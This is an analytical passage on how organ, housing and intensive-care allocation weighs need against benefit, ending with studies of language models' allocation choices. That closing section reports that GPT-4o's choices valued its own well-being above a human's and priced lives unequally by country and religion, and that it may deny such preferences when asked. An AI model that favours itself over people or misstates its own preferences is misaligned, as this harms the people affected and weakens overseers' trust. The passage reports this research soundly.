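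This hardly affects a program that uses weights only to break ties, but it could change the decision of one that maximises total scores. In the example with Dan, Ann's fitted score outweighs Ben's and Cara's together. If annotators with the same preferences had been three times as noisy, the logarithms of the scores would be a third as far apart. Ben's score would be 0.62 and Cara's 0.47, for a total of 1.09, and the program would choose the ring. It could therefore treat two patients instead of three because people answered an online survey more consistently.

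### Benefit, need or desert?

Even the order of the patients doesn't show what annotators were comparing. An annotator who chooses a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old may be comparing gains, since the younger patient can probably expect more years from a new kidney. The annotator may also be comparing levels. Someone who dies at 30 has had 40 fewer years than someone who dies at 70, so the annotator might think the younger patient is worse off over her whole life and favour her even if she would gain less. The profiles in Freedman and colleagues' survey don't give the expected gain, so we can't tell from the choices whether annotators were comparing gains, levels or both. In the first survey, only eight people had named anything like life expectancy or quality of life after surgery as a feature to consider, and the researchers left it out.

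The kidney interviews showed that drinking is just as ambiguous. Focus groups in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* gave the same two reasons. One participant spoke of people who need an organ because of "negligence", and another pointed to heavy drinkers' worse results after a transplant. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* distinguishes four possible grounds for giving such patients lower priority, of which only the last is a judgement about benefit: they are responsible for their illness, they should bear the consequences of their own choices, they have broken an agreement, and treatment will help them less.

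The fitted scores suggest that benefit wasn't the only consideration. They predict that annotators would choose a 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker about 40% of the time when neither has cancer. Annotators who cared only about extra years of life would make that choice only if they believed the younger patient's past drinking reduced those years more than being 40 years older would. Some may have believed this, since they weren't given a prognosis, but it seems more likely that many held the drinking against the patient. That would fit the observation in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* that surveys consistently find public support for counting patients' "own fault". The same article argues that addiction is a treatable illness with causes largely beyond the patient's control. Annotators who accepted that might change their votes without changing their estimate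 of anybody's benefit.

The smaller of the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* offers better evidence, because its descriptions did give the expected gain. In three of the repeated pairs, both patients would gain two decades of life, yet in two of those pairs a large majority of choices went to the same patient. In one, 92% of choices favored a patient who had two children, no criminal record and two drinks a day over a patient who had no children, had committed two serious crimes and didn't drink. Years of life gained can't explain this. Urgency probably can't either, because participants first read that whoever missed out would probably die within a year, according to Sheraz and colleagues' description of the survey. The choices must reflect something else, such as the children's welfare, the crimes or a guess about how good the extra years would be.

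The third pair was closer, with 59% of choices favoring a patient with one child and two serious crimes, who didn't drink, over a patient with no children and no crimes, who had two drinks a day. This may mean annotators cared a great deal about the child, or that some disapproved of the drinking. Drinking varied together with crimes and children in all three pairs, so the results don't show how many people would turn down a drinker who would benefit just as much.

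## Do organ, housing and intensive care systems favour the worst off or those who gain most?

From 2005 until March 2023, the US transplant system used a published formula, the lung allocation score, to rank patients who needed a lung. Researchers who study people's choices between kidney patients have to guess how much need and benefit counted, but in this formula anyone can read the weights. Hartwig (2024), in *Navigating the Future of Lung Allocation*, sets out the calculation. It starts from two estimates for each patient: how many days of the next year they can expect to live without a transplant, and how many days of the first year after a transplant they can expect to live. The raw score is

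days with a transplant − 2 × days without one.

This is the same as

(days with a transplant − days without one) − days without one.

The part in brackets is the patient's gain. The longer a patient could expect to live without a transplant, the more the rest of the formula lowers their score, so it favours the worse off. The formula therefore adds a comparison of how much patients would gain to a comparison of how badly off they are, and gives a day of life the same weight in both.

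Suppose Ann and Ben both need lungs. Ann can expect to live 100 days without a transplant and 250 with one, while Ben can expect 150 days without and 320 with. The system calculated a raw score by subtracting twice the days expected without a transplant from the days expected with one, which gives Ann 250 − 200 = 50 and Ben 320 − 300 = 20. It converted raw scores to a scale from 0 to 100 by adding 730, dividing by 1,095 and multiplying by 100, so Ann gets 71.2 and Ben gets 68.5. Ann ranks first, although she would gain 150 days and Ben would gain 170.

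The formula isn't quite prioritarian in the sense of the third section, where a welfare weight multiplies a person's gain. A patient who would die at once with or without new lungs has a raw score of 0, which converts to 66.7. Another patient, who would live 300 days without a transplant and the full 365 with one, scores only 45.2. The first patient ranks higher because the points for being badly off don't depend on gaining anything from the transplant. A prioritarian would multiply the first patient's gain of zero by some weight and still get zero. Doctors would prevent this waste by refusing to list such a patient, but the score alone would not prevent it.

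Need and benefit conflict in this formula only when patients differ in how long they would live after a transplant. If Ann and Ben would both survive the whole year, Ann would gain 265 days and Ben 215, so the worse-off patient would also gain more. The assumption that both would survive the year is often close to the truth. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes US allocation policy, and the chair of its lung committee said at a meeting on 21 October 2020 that it was almost a given that recipients would live for a year, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2020). Counting only one year made the conflict look small. Another member complained that older patients with many medical problems sometimes received lungs ahead of younger ones who could have lived much longer with them.

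### Asking people for the weights

Distance zones also took priority over the score. A patient with a score of 90 who was 251 nautical miles from the donor ranked below a patient with a score of 30 who was 249 miles away. The OPTN decided to replace the zones with a single composite score that would include distance, and it needed a weight for each part.

It began with an online exercise between August and October 2020, in which participants compared six attributes in pairs: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, being biologically hard to match, being under 18, having once donated an organ, and efficient placement, which mostly meant being near the donor. Minutes of an earlier October meeting, also from the OPTN (2020), record nearly 200 participants. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients, 9% worked for the organisations that recover organs from donors,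 and 5% described themselves as general public or other. The 57 people counted as patients included relatives and donors, and only 17% of them, about ten, were waiting for a transplant or had a family member who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

For each pair, participants said which attribute mattered more and rated the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for combining such answers, treats the ratings as ratios. Suppose a participant rates urgency 3 against survival, survival 3 against placement, and urgency 5 against placement. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply a rating of 9 (3 × 3) for urgency against placement, not 5. The method reconciles them by multiplying each attribute's ratings, including a 1 for the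 comparison with itself, and taking the cube root.

| Attribute | Ratings against urgency, survival and placement | Cube root of their product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1, 3, 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/3, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Placement | 1/5, 1/3, 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

With six attributes the arithmetic is longer, but the idea is the same.

Participants state how strong their preferences are, so a careful annotator doesn't gain influence merely by being consistent, as can happen with the Bradley–Terry model. But somebody who rates urgency 5 may mean only that it matters a lot more, not that it matters five times as much. The exercise also didn't say how many days of urgency participants should weigh against how many days of survival. When staff later turned the weights into concrete trade-offs, one committee member found some of them unsettling and said that including numbers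 in the questions would have changed the answers. Staff had considered more detailed scenarios but believed that these work less well with patients.

Most groups ranked being under 18 and survival after transplant near the top, with urgency in the middle. People from organ recovery organisations ranked previous donors highest and gave more weight to efficient placement than other groups did. The OPTN suggested that they might have ranked previous donors highest because of their experience with kidneys, where previous donors already have priority.

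The committee also did the exercise, and it weighted urgency and survival differently from the wider community. The table expresses each set of weights as an exchange rate and applies it to Ann and Ben. The rate is the number of extra days of life after a transplant that count as much as one fewer day of life without it.

| Source of the rate | Exchange rate | Value of Ann's 50 fewer days without a transplant | Value of Ben's 70 extra days with one | First in line |
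|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 2.8 | 140 | 70 | Ann |
| Old lung score | 2 | 100 | 70 | Ann |
| Gain alone | 1 | 50 | 70 | Ben |
| Community | 0.9 | 45 | 70 | Ben |

Taken literally, the community's rate is slightly worse for the badly off than ranking by gain alone, because for the same gain, each extra day a patient could live without a transplant adds a tenth of a day to the score. The community may not have intended this, and a rate so close to 1 is better read as support for ranking by gain.

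Even that reading is doubtful, because the two groups seem to have been weighing different things. The exercise defined survival as living for one year. Committee members said they had used that definition and would have answered differently about longer survival, while many community members commented on the long term. So the gap between 2.8 and 0.9 doesn't show that doctors cared more than patients about the worst off. The two groups might have agreed if the question had specified five years.

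### Weights from a computer's rankings

The OPTN also wanted to know what weights the existing rules implied. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) estimated them from 6,466 lists of patients that the matching computer produced for adult donors in 2018. It used the ranking version of the logit model that the third section described for Mexico's anti-poverty programme. The fitted score rises by 0.040 for each point of the lung allocation score and falls by 0.007 for each nautical mile, so one point offsets about 5.7 nautical miles.

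These "preferences" came from a computer applying fixed rules, not from a person, and running it again on the same patients would have given the same list. The model still needs a random term, but only because a smooth score cannot exactly match rules with sharp boundaries. The fit was good overall, with a correlation above 0.9 between the fitted and actual rankings.

Committee members learned that current policy gave placement efficiency a weight of 81%, compared with 9% in their own answers and 10% in the community's. Stewart and colleagues measured an attribute's importance as the difference between its best and worst possible scores. The farthest patient in the data was 4,415 miles away, so the range for distance was 30.9, compared with 3.8 for the lung score, 2.0 for blood type and 1.6 for age. Distance therefore made up 81% of the total. If the farthest patient had been 1,000 miles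 away, the same coefficients would have given distance a weight of 48%. Like the rescaled utilities in the sixth section, these weights depend on the most extreme option included.

The exchange rates avoid this problem, and they show that distance did dominate. Under the old rules, one fewer day of expected survival without a transplant counted as much as being 1.2 miles closer. The community's answers implied 27 miles and the committee's implied 47, so both groups wanted distance to matter much less relative to urgency than it did.

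### Different ways of being worst off

When the committee discussed each pair of attributes in October 2020, 13 of the 15 people polled put being under 18 ahead of medical urgency. They did not always do so because children gain more. Staff reported that only about half of recipients under 18 survive for five years, and one member was comfortable with a 50-year-old losing out to a 14-year-old even if the 50-year-old would live longer, because that patient had already had 50 years. This is the fair innings argument, which is a level comparison over whole lives. A patient dying today is worst off over the coming months, but a stable teenager may be worse off if we count all the years each has had.

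Another member objected that a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old with the same illness are hardly different, and that the 19-year-old might be closer to death. A score that gives full points for youth at 17 and none at 18 poorly fits the fair innings argument. That argument supports giving a 19-year-old priority over a 70-year-old, but the score gives neither of them any points for age.

The OPTN had different weights simulated before it settled on a set. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) tested six versions on patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Three versions gave urgency and survival equal weight, and three gave urgency twice as much weight as survival. The old rules led to 435 deaths on the simulated waiting list. The table gives the number of deaths under each new version.

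| Urgency to survival | Placement efficiency 10% | Placement efficiency 15% | Placement efficiency 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| 2 to 1 | 231 | 236 | 247 |

The number of transplants hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from sending lungs to different people. Every version cut deaths by at least 36%, which suggests that loosening the distance rules mattered more than the balance between need and benefit.

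The adopted weights count urgency and survival after transplant equally. In simulations, doubling the weight on urgency led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list, while equal weights gave more transplants to the patients predicted to live longest afterwards. But the simulations followed recipients for only two years, and their survival over that time was similar under every set of weights tested. Most of the benefit that could justify accepting the 29 deaths would therefore come later, if at all.

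### The score in use

The composite score came into use on 9 March 2023. The second column below gives its original weights, and the third gives those in force since May 2026.

| Part of the score | Weight from 2023 | Weight from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
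| Under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Previous living donor | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

This is a formula, not a model learned from anyone's choices. Statistical models trained on past patients predict how long each patient will live, but a committee set the weights. The committee was free to depart from the survey and did. In the October 2020 poll, for instance, 10 of 15 people wanted to drop the priority for previous donors, yet that priority kept a 5% weight.

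The two parts each have a weight of 25%, but one covers a year and the other covers five, so a day doesn't count equally in both. If points rise in a straight line across each period, one day is 1/365 of the first scale and 1/1,825 of the second. One fewer day of expected survival without a transplant therefore counts as much as five more days after it. Because the periods differ in length, subtracting one estimate from the other no longer gives the patient's gain.

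The longer period reveals conflicts between urgency and survival that the old score did not show. Suppose Ann would live 100 days in the next year without a transplant and 600 days in the five years after one, while Ben would live 150 and 1,000. With straight-line scales and weights of 25% each for urgency and survival, Ann gets 18.2 + 8.2 = 26.4 points and Ben gets 14.7 + 13.7 = 28.4, so Ben comes first. If urgency had twice the weight of survival, as in the simulation's other versions, Ann would lead by 29.7 to 28.8.

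The benefit of a transplant also depends on how long the patient would have lived without it. In a comment on *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, published by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that the score disadvantages older people with pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that can kill quickly. These patients live a median of about 4.9 years after a transplant, less than younger recipients do, but someone who would otherwise die within months gains nearly all of that time. The urgency points are meant to capture this gain, so the doctors' complaint is about whether their 25% weight is enough.

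Early results were good. Hartwig compared the year before the change with the year after. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, the transplant rate rose by 16.6%, and the most urgent patients had the highest transplant rates. The median distance between donor and hospital doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles. A comparison of two years can't separate the effect of the score from other changes in transplantation. However, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of several early analyses, also reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

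Choosing weights to help hard-to-match patients didn't ensure that they would benefit. In the simulation, patients with type O blood got transplants more often under every new version. But according to Neeraj Sinha, another commenter on HRSA's proposal, their transplant rate declined after March 2023, and the OPTN had to give them more points that September.

The 2026 change was about logistics. HRSA had found that hospitals and organ recovery organisations were increasingly departing from the official order, and in November 2025 the OPTN's board voted to give nearness more weight. A later comment to HRSA dates the amendment to 7 May 2026. All the other weights shrank by the same proportion, so the relative weight of urgency and survival stayed the same. The amendment changed how far a lung will travel for a patient who is sicker, younger or harder to match.

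The lung committee had opposed this unanimously. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) cited modelling which indicated that the change would increase waiting-list deaths, especially among hard-to-match patients. It also argued that departures from the official order had largely stopped on their own. In Valapour and colleagues' simulation, raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, with urgency and survival weighted equally, added nine deaths, although that version took the extra 5% only from urgency and survival. The likely harm seems small compared with the improvement since 2023, but it falls on patients whom the earlier weights deliberately protected.

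### Kidneys and pancreases

The OPTN ran similar exercises for kidneys and pancreases between January and March 2022. The kidney exercise had 431 participants, of whom 65% worked at transplant hospitals and 10% were patients (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). The pancreas exercise had 390, with a similar mix (White, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Participants gave the highest priority to urgency for kidneys and to being hard to match for pancreases, and the lowest to placement efficiency for both.

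This time the questions described patients, but only extreme ones. In one comparison, participants strongly preferred a kidney patient who could no longer have dialysis over an "excellent longevity-matched candidate". Several commented that the first patient would die without a transplant. That patient was therefore the worst off and probably also had the most to gain, so the preference is poor evidence for how to weigh urgency against survival when the two conflict.

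Larkin reports the results in two ways. One counts every participant equally, so hospital staff dominate. The other gives six groups equal weight. The group for the general public and others had only about 1% of participants, or roughly four people, so each of them counted about 65 times as much as a hospital professional. Neither version is neutral, and neither gives patients more weight for having more at stake.

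Neither kidneys nor pancreases had a composite score by early 2025. HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes a committee still working on its models and on how to waste fewer kidneys, and OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata, Winter 2025* (2025) reports similar work. Later that year, HRSA told the OPTN to pause policy development on composite scores until it had dealt with departures from the official allocation order (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). The latest kidney and pancreas updates on HRSA's project list date from winter 2025.

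### Vulnerability and benefit in housing

Homeless services in Los Angeles used a simpler rule, at least in principle, and ranked people by how badly off they were. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes the VI-SPDAT, a 35-item questionnaire about a person's housing history, risks, daily functioning and health. The answers produce a score from 0 to 17, where 17 is the most vulnerable. People who scored 8 or more joined a queue for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager, and those with higher scores went first.

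The questionnaire's creators have said repeatedly that they didn't design it for this. Its score is a level comparison that depends on what people report about themselves, and they don't all report in the same way. White clients tended to score higher than others, and reviews found that the score doesn't accurately measure vulnerability. If two people are equally vulnerable but one tends to score two points lower, the effect on the queue is the same as adding 2 to that person's welfare scale, because a lower score means less vulnerability. The table for Ann and Ben in the first section showed that changing one person's zero in this way can reverse a comparison of levels. Officials also suspected that some clients and case managers exaggerated, knowing that a high score leads to housing. Los Angeles now uses a revised questionnaire, and the score determines who is eligible rather than who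 comes first.

Researchers have proposed ranking people by benefit instead. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 policymakers a system that uses past records to predict how likely each person is to leave homelessness with supportive housing, with short-term rental help or with services alone. The system then assigns people to queues to maximise the number expected to leave homelessness. This requires comparing only how much each person would gain. Someone whose chance would rise from 50% to 80% gets the home ahead of someone whose chance would rise from 20% to 30%, although the second person is more likely to stay homeless either way.

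The two approaches evidently pick different people. On historical data, the system was predicted to help about 300 more people leave homelessness than the actual allocation had, an increase of 2 percentage points. It had the same number of homes to give out, so it must have given some of them to different people. But the actual allocation was not based purely on vulnerability. Staff also considered eligibility rules and case workers' knowledge, and one official said that they had to comply when a politician asked for a particular person to be housed. We therefore can't infer from the 300 how many people would lose a home if Los Angeles switched from ranking by vulnerability to ranking by benefit.

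*Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters. It uses records from another homeless system and estimates of each household's chance of a successful exit with each service. The benefit of a service varied between groups, such as households with and without children. Which of these two groups the actual allocation appeared to favour depended on whether the measure was how far households were above their worst option or below their best.

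A hypothetical example shows how this happens.

| Households | Chance with worst service | Chance with best service | Chance with the service received | Gain over worst | Shortfall from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With children | 40% | 80% | 65% | 25 points | 15 points |
| Without children | 50% | 70% | 62% | 12 points | 8 points |

The allocation favours families with children when measured by each household's gain over its worst option, but favours households without children when measured by the shortfall from its best. A household's gain and shortfall always add up to the distance between its best and worst options, which is 40 points for families with children and 20 for households without. Mashiat and colleagues prove that no allocation can equalise both measures across the two groups unless this distance is, on average, the same for both. Better predictions wouldn't resolve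 the conflict, because it comes from real differences in what the services can do for each group.

They also note that US policy explicitly aims to serve the most vulnerable, yet judges services by how many of their clients become homeless again. An agency that serves the most vulnerable may score badly on this measure, because those people are likely to have the worst outcomes even if they gain the most. Most of the algorithms in this field don't measure gain. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reviewed 57 papers and found that 53.4% of the models predicted people's risk, while 25.9% dealt with allocating resources.

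The Los Angeles policymakers were mostly open to an AI system that assisted human staff. Four viewed the idea more favourably after the interview, and only one was opposed throughout. But they disagreed about what the system should equalise. Black clients receive supportive housing at least as often as other groups but return to homelessness much more often, so equal rates of housing would leave unequal results. One policymaker preferred equal rates anyway, fearing that predictions of success would repeat past discrimination, and another replied that not everyone needs supportive housing. Several also doubted the records, which often don't show what happened to people after they moved in and so give a system that ranks by benefit little to learn from.

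### Intensive care

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to learn which housing policy officials prefer without asking them to state their weights. Officials choose between two policies at a time, and the method uses their choices to rule out weights. It then recommends the policy with the best guaranteed result across the weights that remain.

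Suppose a hospital is choosing between two policies for intensive care. On scales from 0 to 100, policy A scores 80 for lives saved and 20 for access for the sickest, and policy B scores 50 and 60. Earlier answers imply a weight on lives saved of between 0.4 and 0.7. A's total could be as low as 44 and B's can't fall below 53, so the method recommends B. If the hospital can ask one more question, it could ask for a choice between A and B. An answer of A means the weight is at least 0.57, and an answer of B means it is at most 0.57. Either way, the chosen policy then scores at least 54.3. The method looks for questions that raise this guaranteed minimum the most, and it can allow for some mistaken answers.

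In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) tried the method on 193 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce hospital resources. The policies it recommended had 21% higher utility than those recommended after randomly chosen questions. Utility measures how well a policy matches the participant's preferences, so the result shows that well-chosen questions identify those preferences better. It doesn't show that patients would do better, or whether the participants were right about whom to save.

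Participants who compare policies can see how each policy affects everyone, but their choices still don't show how they compare one person's welfare with another's. The table lists three hypothetical patients who need the last intensive care bed.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance with the bed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Ben | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
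| Cara | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

Ann is worst off, Ben would gain most, and Cara is the most likely to survive if she gets the bed. A hospital that ranked patients by their chance of surviving with treatment would choose Cara, who needs the bed least and would gain least from it. This policy would look like the best of the three if the hospital described it to participants by the share of intensive care patients who survive. Giving the bed to Ben would save more lives, but participants could see that only if the description also counted patients turned away.

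## What comparisons do language models make when they allocate?

A hospital could also describe Ann, Ben and Cara to a language model and ask which of them should get the last intensive care bed. The model would name one of them, but nobody could look up how much need and benefit counted in its choice, as they can for the lung score. To find out, researchers give a model many choices and fit scores to its answers, much as developers do with annotators' answers.

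### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short statements about the world and asked which state they would prefer. In one pair, the options were saving a child from terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

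They fitted a relative of the probit model from the health surveys. Each outcome x has an average utility μx and its own amount of noise σx, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve.

To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people in each country and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate comes from the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If the curves have the same a, one life in the first country has the same utility as exp((b1 − b2)/a) lives in the second. The table shows hypothetical cases in which the utility of one Japanese life is 2.3 higher than that of one American life.

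| Response to numbers (a) | American lives that match one Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 |

Doubling all the utilities doubles both a and the gap of 2.3, so the rate stays the same. The rate therefore doesn't depend on how noisy a model's answers are overall, which is an advantage over comparing two annotators' scores. But it does depend on how much the model's choices respond to the number of lives. If the choices are nearly the same for ten lives as for a hundred, a moderate preference for one country becomes an enormous exchange rate. A rate of ten to one also means that the model is indifferent between one life in one country and ten in the other. In the middle row, if the two squared noise terms add up to 1, the model would pick one Japanese life over nine American lives only 54% of the time.

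Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices that treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. About ten Christian lives were equal to one atheist life. When the researchers asked about years of healthy life, GPT-4o's choices put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. The researchers tested 23 models for consistency, but they report the country and religion rates only for GPT-4o.

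These rates, like any choice between two people, combine a welfare weight with an expected gain. Extra years of life can't explain the country results, because life expectancy is lower in Pakistan than in the United States. The choices might reflect a judgement that people in some countries are worse off, but that wouldn't explain Japan's position. The choices may not express a considered comparison of welfare.

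When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked A whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted scores more predictive for many models. But a habit of picking one letter would produce the same pattern, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had compared the outcomes and found them equal.

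The fitted utilities stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put unrelated software logs before the questions. The researchers concluded that large models have coherent value systems, but none of these changes altered the task the model was performing.

### The same lives in a news article and on Reddit

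In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with a neutral version that asked only the question. The models could reason at some length before choosing. The 50 outcomes included averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing various sums of money, saving animals and preventing an AI from being shut down. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each context, ten times in each order.

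The overall order of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This was partly because the list contained extremes such as nuclear war, which stayed near the bottom in every context. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Correlation between contexts for human-life outcomes | Median change in exchange rate |
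|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.80 | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.85 | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 0.80 | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0.95 | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.98 | 3.68 times |

The correlations for human life are weaker evidence of stable preferences than they appear, because a model could reach about 0.75 by always ranking an averted death above an added year of life and ordering the regions at random each time. The scores of 0.80 for the smaller Llama model and Qwen are therefore little evidence of a stable order of regions. Claude's exchange rates changed the most, even though its order hardly changed.

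The last column uses ratios of utilities, with "no change" set at zero. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the ratio is 2. If the ratio is 3.8 in a Reddit post, it has changed by a factor of 1.9. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest ratio across the five contexts by the smallest. The median factor was 2.47 across all pairs and 1.89 for money against human life.

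Some of that movement is probably noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if nothing had changed. Trhlik and colleagues measured the effect of incidental variation on the larger Llama model in a separate experiment on preferences between countries. Changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output. So context has a real effect, though the factor of 2.47 is less certain.

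The reply also measured something different from the original exchange rates, which compare numbers of lives, not utilities. So we can't use 2.47 to work out how far the rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person would move. It could move a long way, because the logarithmic curve magnifies small changes. In the middle row of the first table, reducing the gap from 2.3 to 1.6 would halve the rate from ten to five.

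Mazeika and colleagues' finding of a broadly coherent order holds up in this test, but their exchange rates look specific to one context rather than fixed for a model. The neutral question gave the second most unusual results of the five contexts, after Reddit, so it isn't a natural standard either. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in video blogs and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the context changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects. The effect on a hospital is the same either way, and it would have to test a model on the prompts it plans to use.

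### Choosing between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same kidney choices that people had faced in earlier studies. In one test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and each model made each of the 14 choices 60 times. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less with people about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

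People went against the majority's choice 17.3% of the time, while each model went against its own most common choice between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the human figure covers many people and each model's figure covers one model answering repeatedly. But a hospital that used the model would also ask it repeatedly, so patients whom a minority of people favour would almost never be chosen.

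The models also compared the eight kinds of patient from the kidney exchange survey. Their top two and bottom two matched people's, but many gave drinking priority over age, whereas people did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a lexicographic rule, under which no advantage in one feature can make up for a disadvantage in a more important one. But each feature had only two values, so ordinary weights could produce the same choices. With 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for not having had cancer, the younger patient always scores higher, yet a large enough difference in another feature could still outweigh youth.

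When people disagreed about which of two patients should get a transplant, most models often sided with the minority. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Years gained comes closest to measuring benefit in these patient descriptions, so the models' choices lean towards gain comparisons. Working hours may indicate the patient's health, or just how useful the patient is to others.

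Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite. They described two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, and patient A had not. The kidney could go to A, to B or to one of them at random. In the earlier study that supplied these scenarios, people gave the kidney to A in 67.6% of their answers and to B in 3.2%. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Versions with extended reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%. Most of the remaining answers were to decide at random.

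The models and people rated patient B almost equally responsible for the harmful behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney based on that behaviour, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues examined written reasoning from models that rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In most of it, the model acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment.

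The studies disagree about coin tosses mainly because their scenarios differ. Hosseini and colleagues made the patients identical apart from the behaviour, and equalised its medical effects. When they reworded the random option as "flip a coin", the models still chose it. When need and benefit are equal, an impartial comparison of welfare gives no reason to prefer either patient, so it supports a random choice. Most people apparently also considered what the patients deserved. Their choices are better evidence that people weigh desert than the kidney exchange survey, where heavy drinking might also have meant a smaller benefit.

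Together, the two results suggest that models penalise drinking when it may signal a worse outcome, but much less when it is only a fact about the patient's past. In Hosseini and colleagues' hip replacement version, where smoking makes recovery harder, the models gave the operation to the non-smoker in 23% of cases, compared with 16% for kidneys. This difference fits the explanation only weakly and was not statistically significant. The two kidney studies also tested different models.

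Some models departed from the pattern. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B in about 20% of cases. What patient B had known about the risks also affected the models' choices more than people's. Among versions without extended reasoning, the share choosing A fell from 37.4% when B had known about the risks to 12.6% when B had no easy way to find out.

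### Equal shares, need and output

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), Zhao, Han and colleagues gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two actions that doctors could defend, and the researchers labelled each action with the value it mainly served, such as benefit to the patient, respect for the patient's wishes or justice. The models saw only the case and had to answer "A" or "B". When one of the actions served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other value.

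Zhao and colleagues divide justice into four kinds: priority for the greatest need, help for disadvantaged groups, equal distribution and the greatest overall benefit. Most of the models' choices of justice fell under equal distribution. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models may give too little weight to how ill a patient is.

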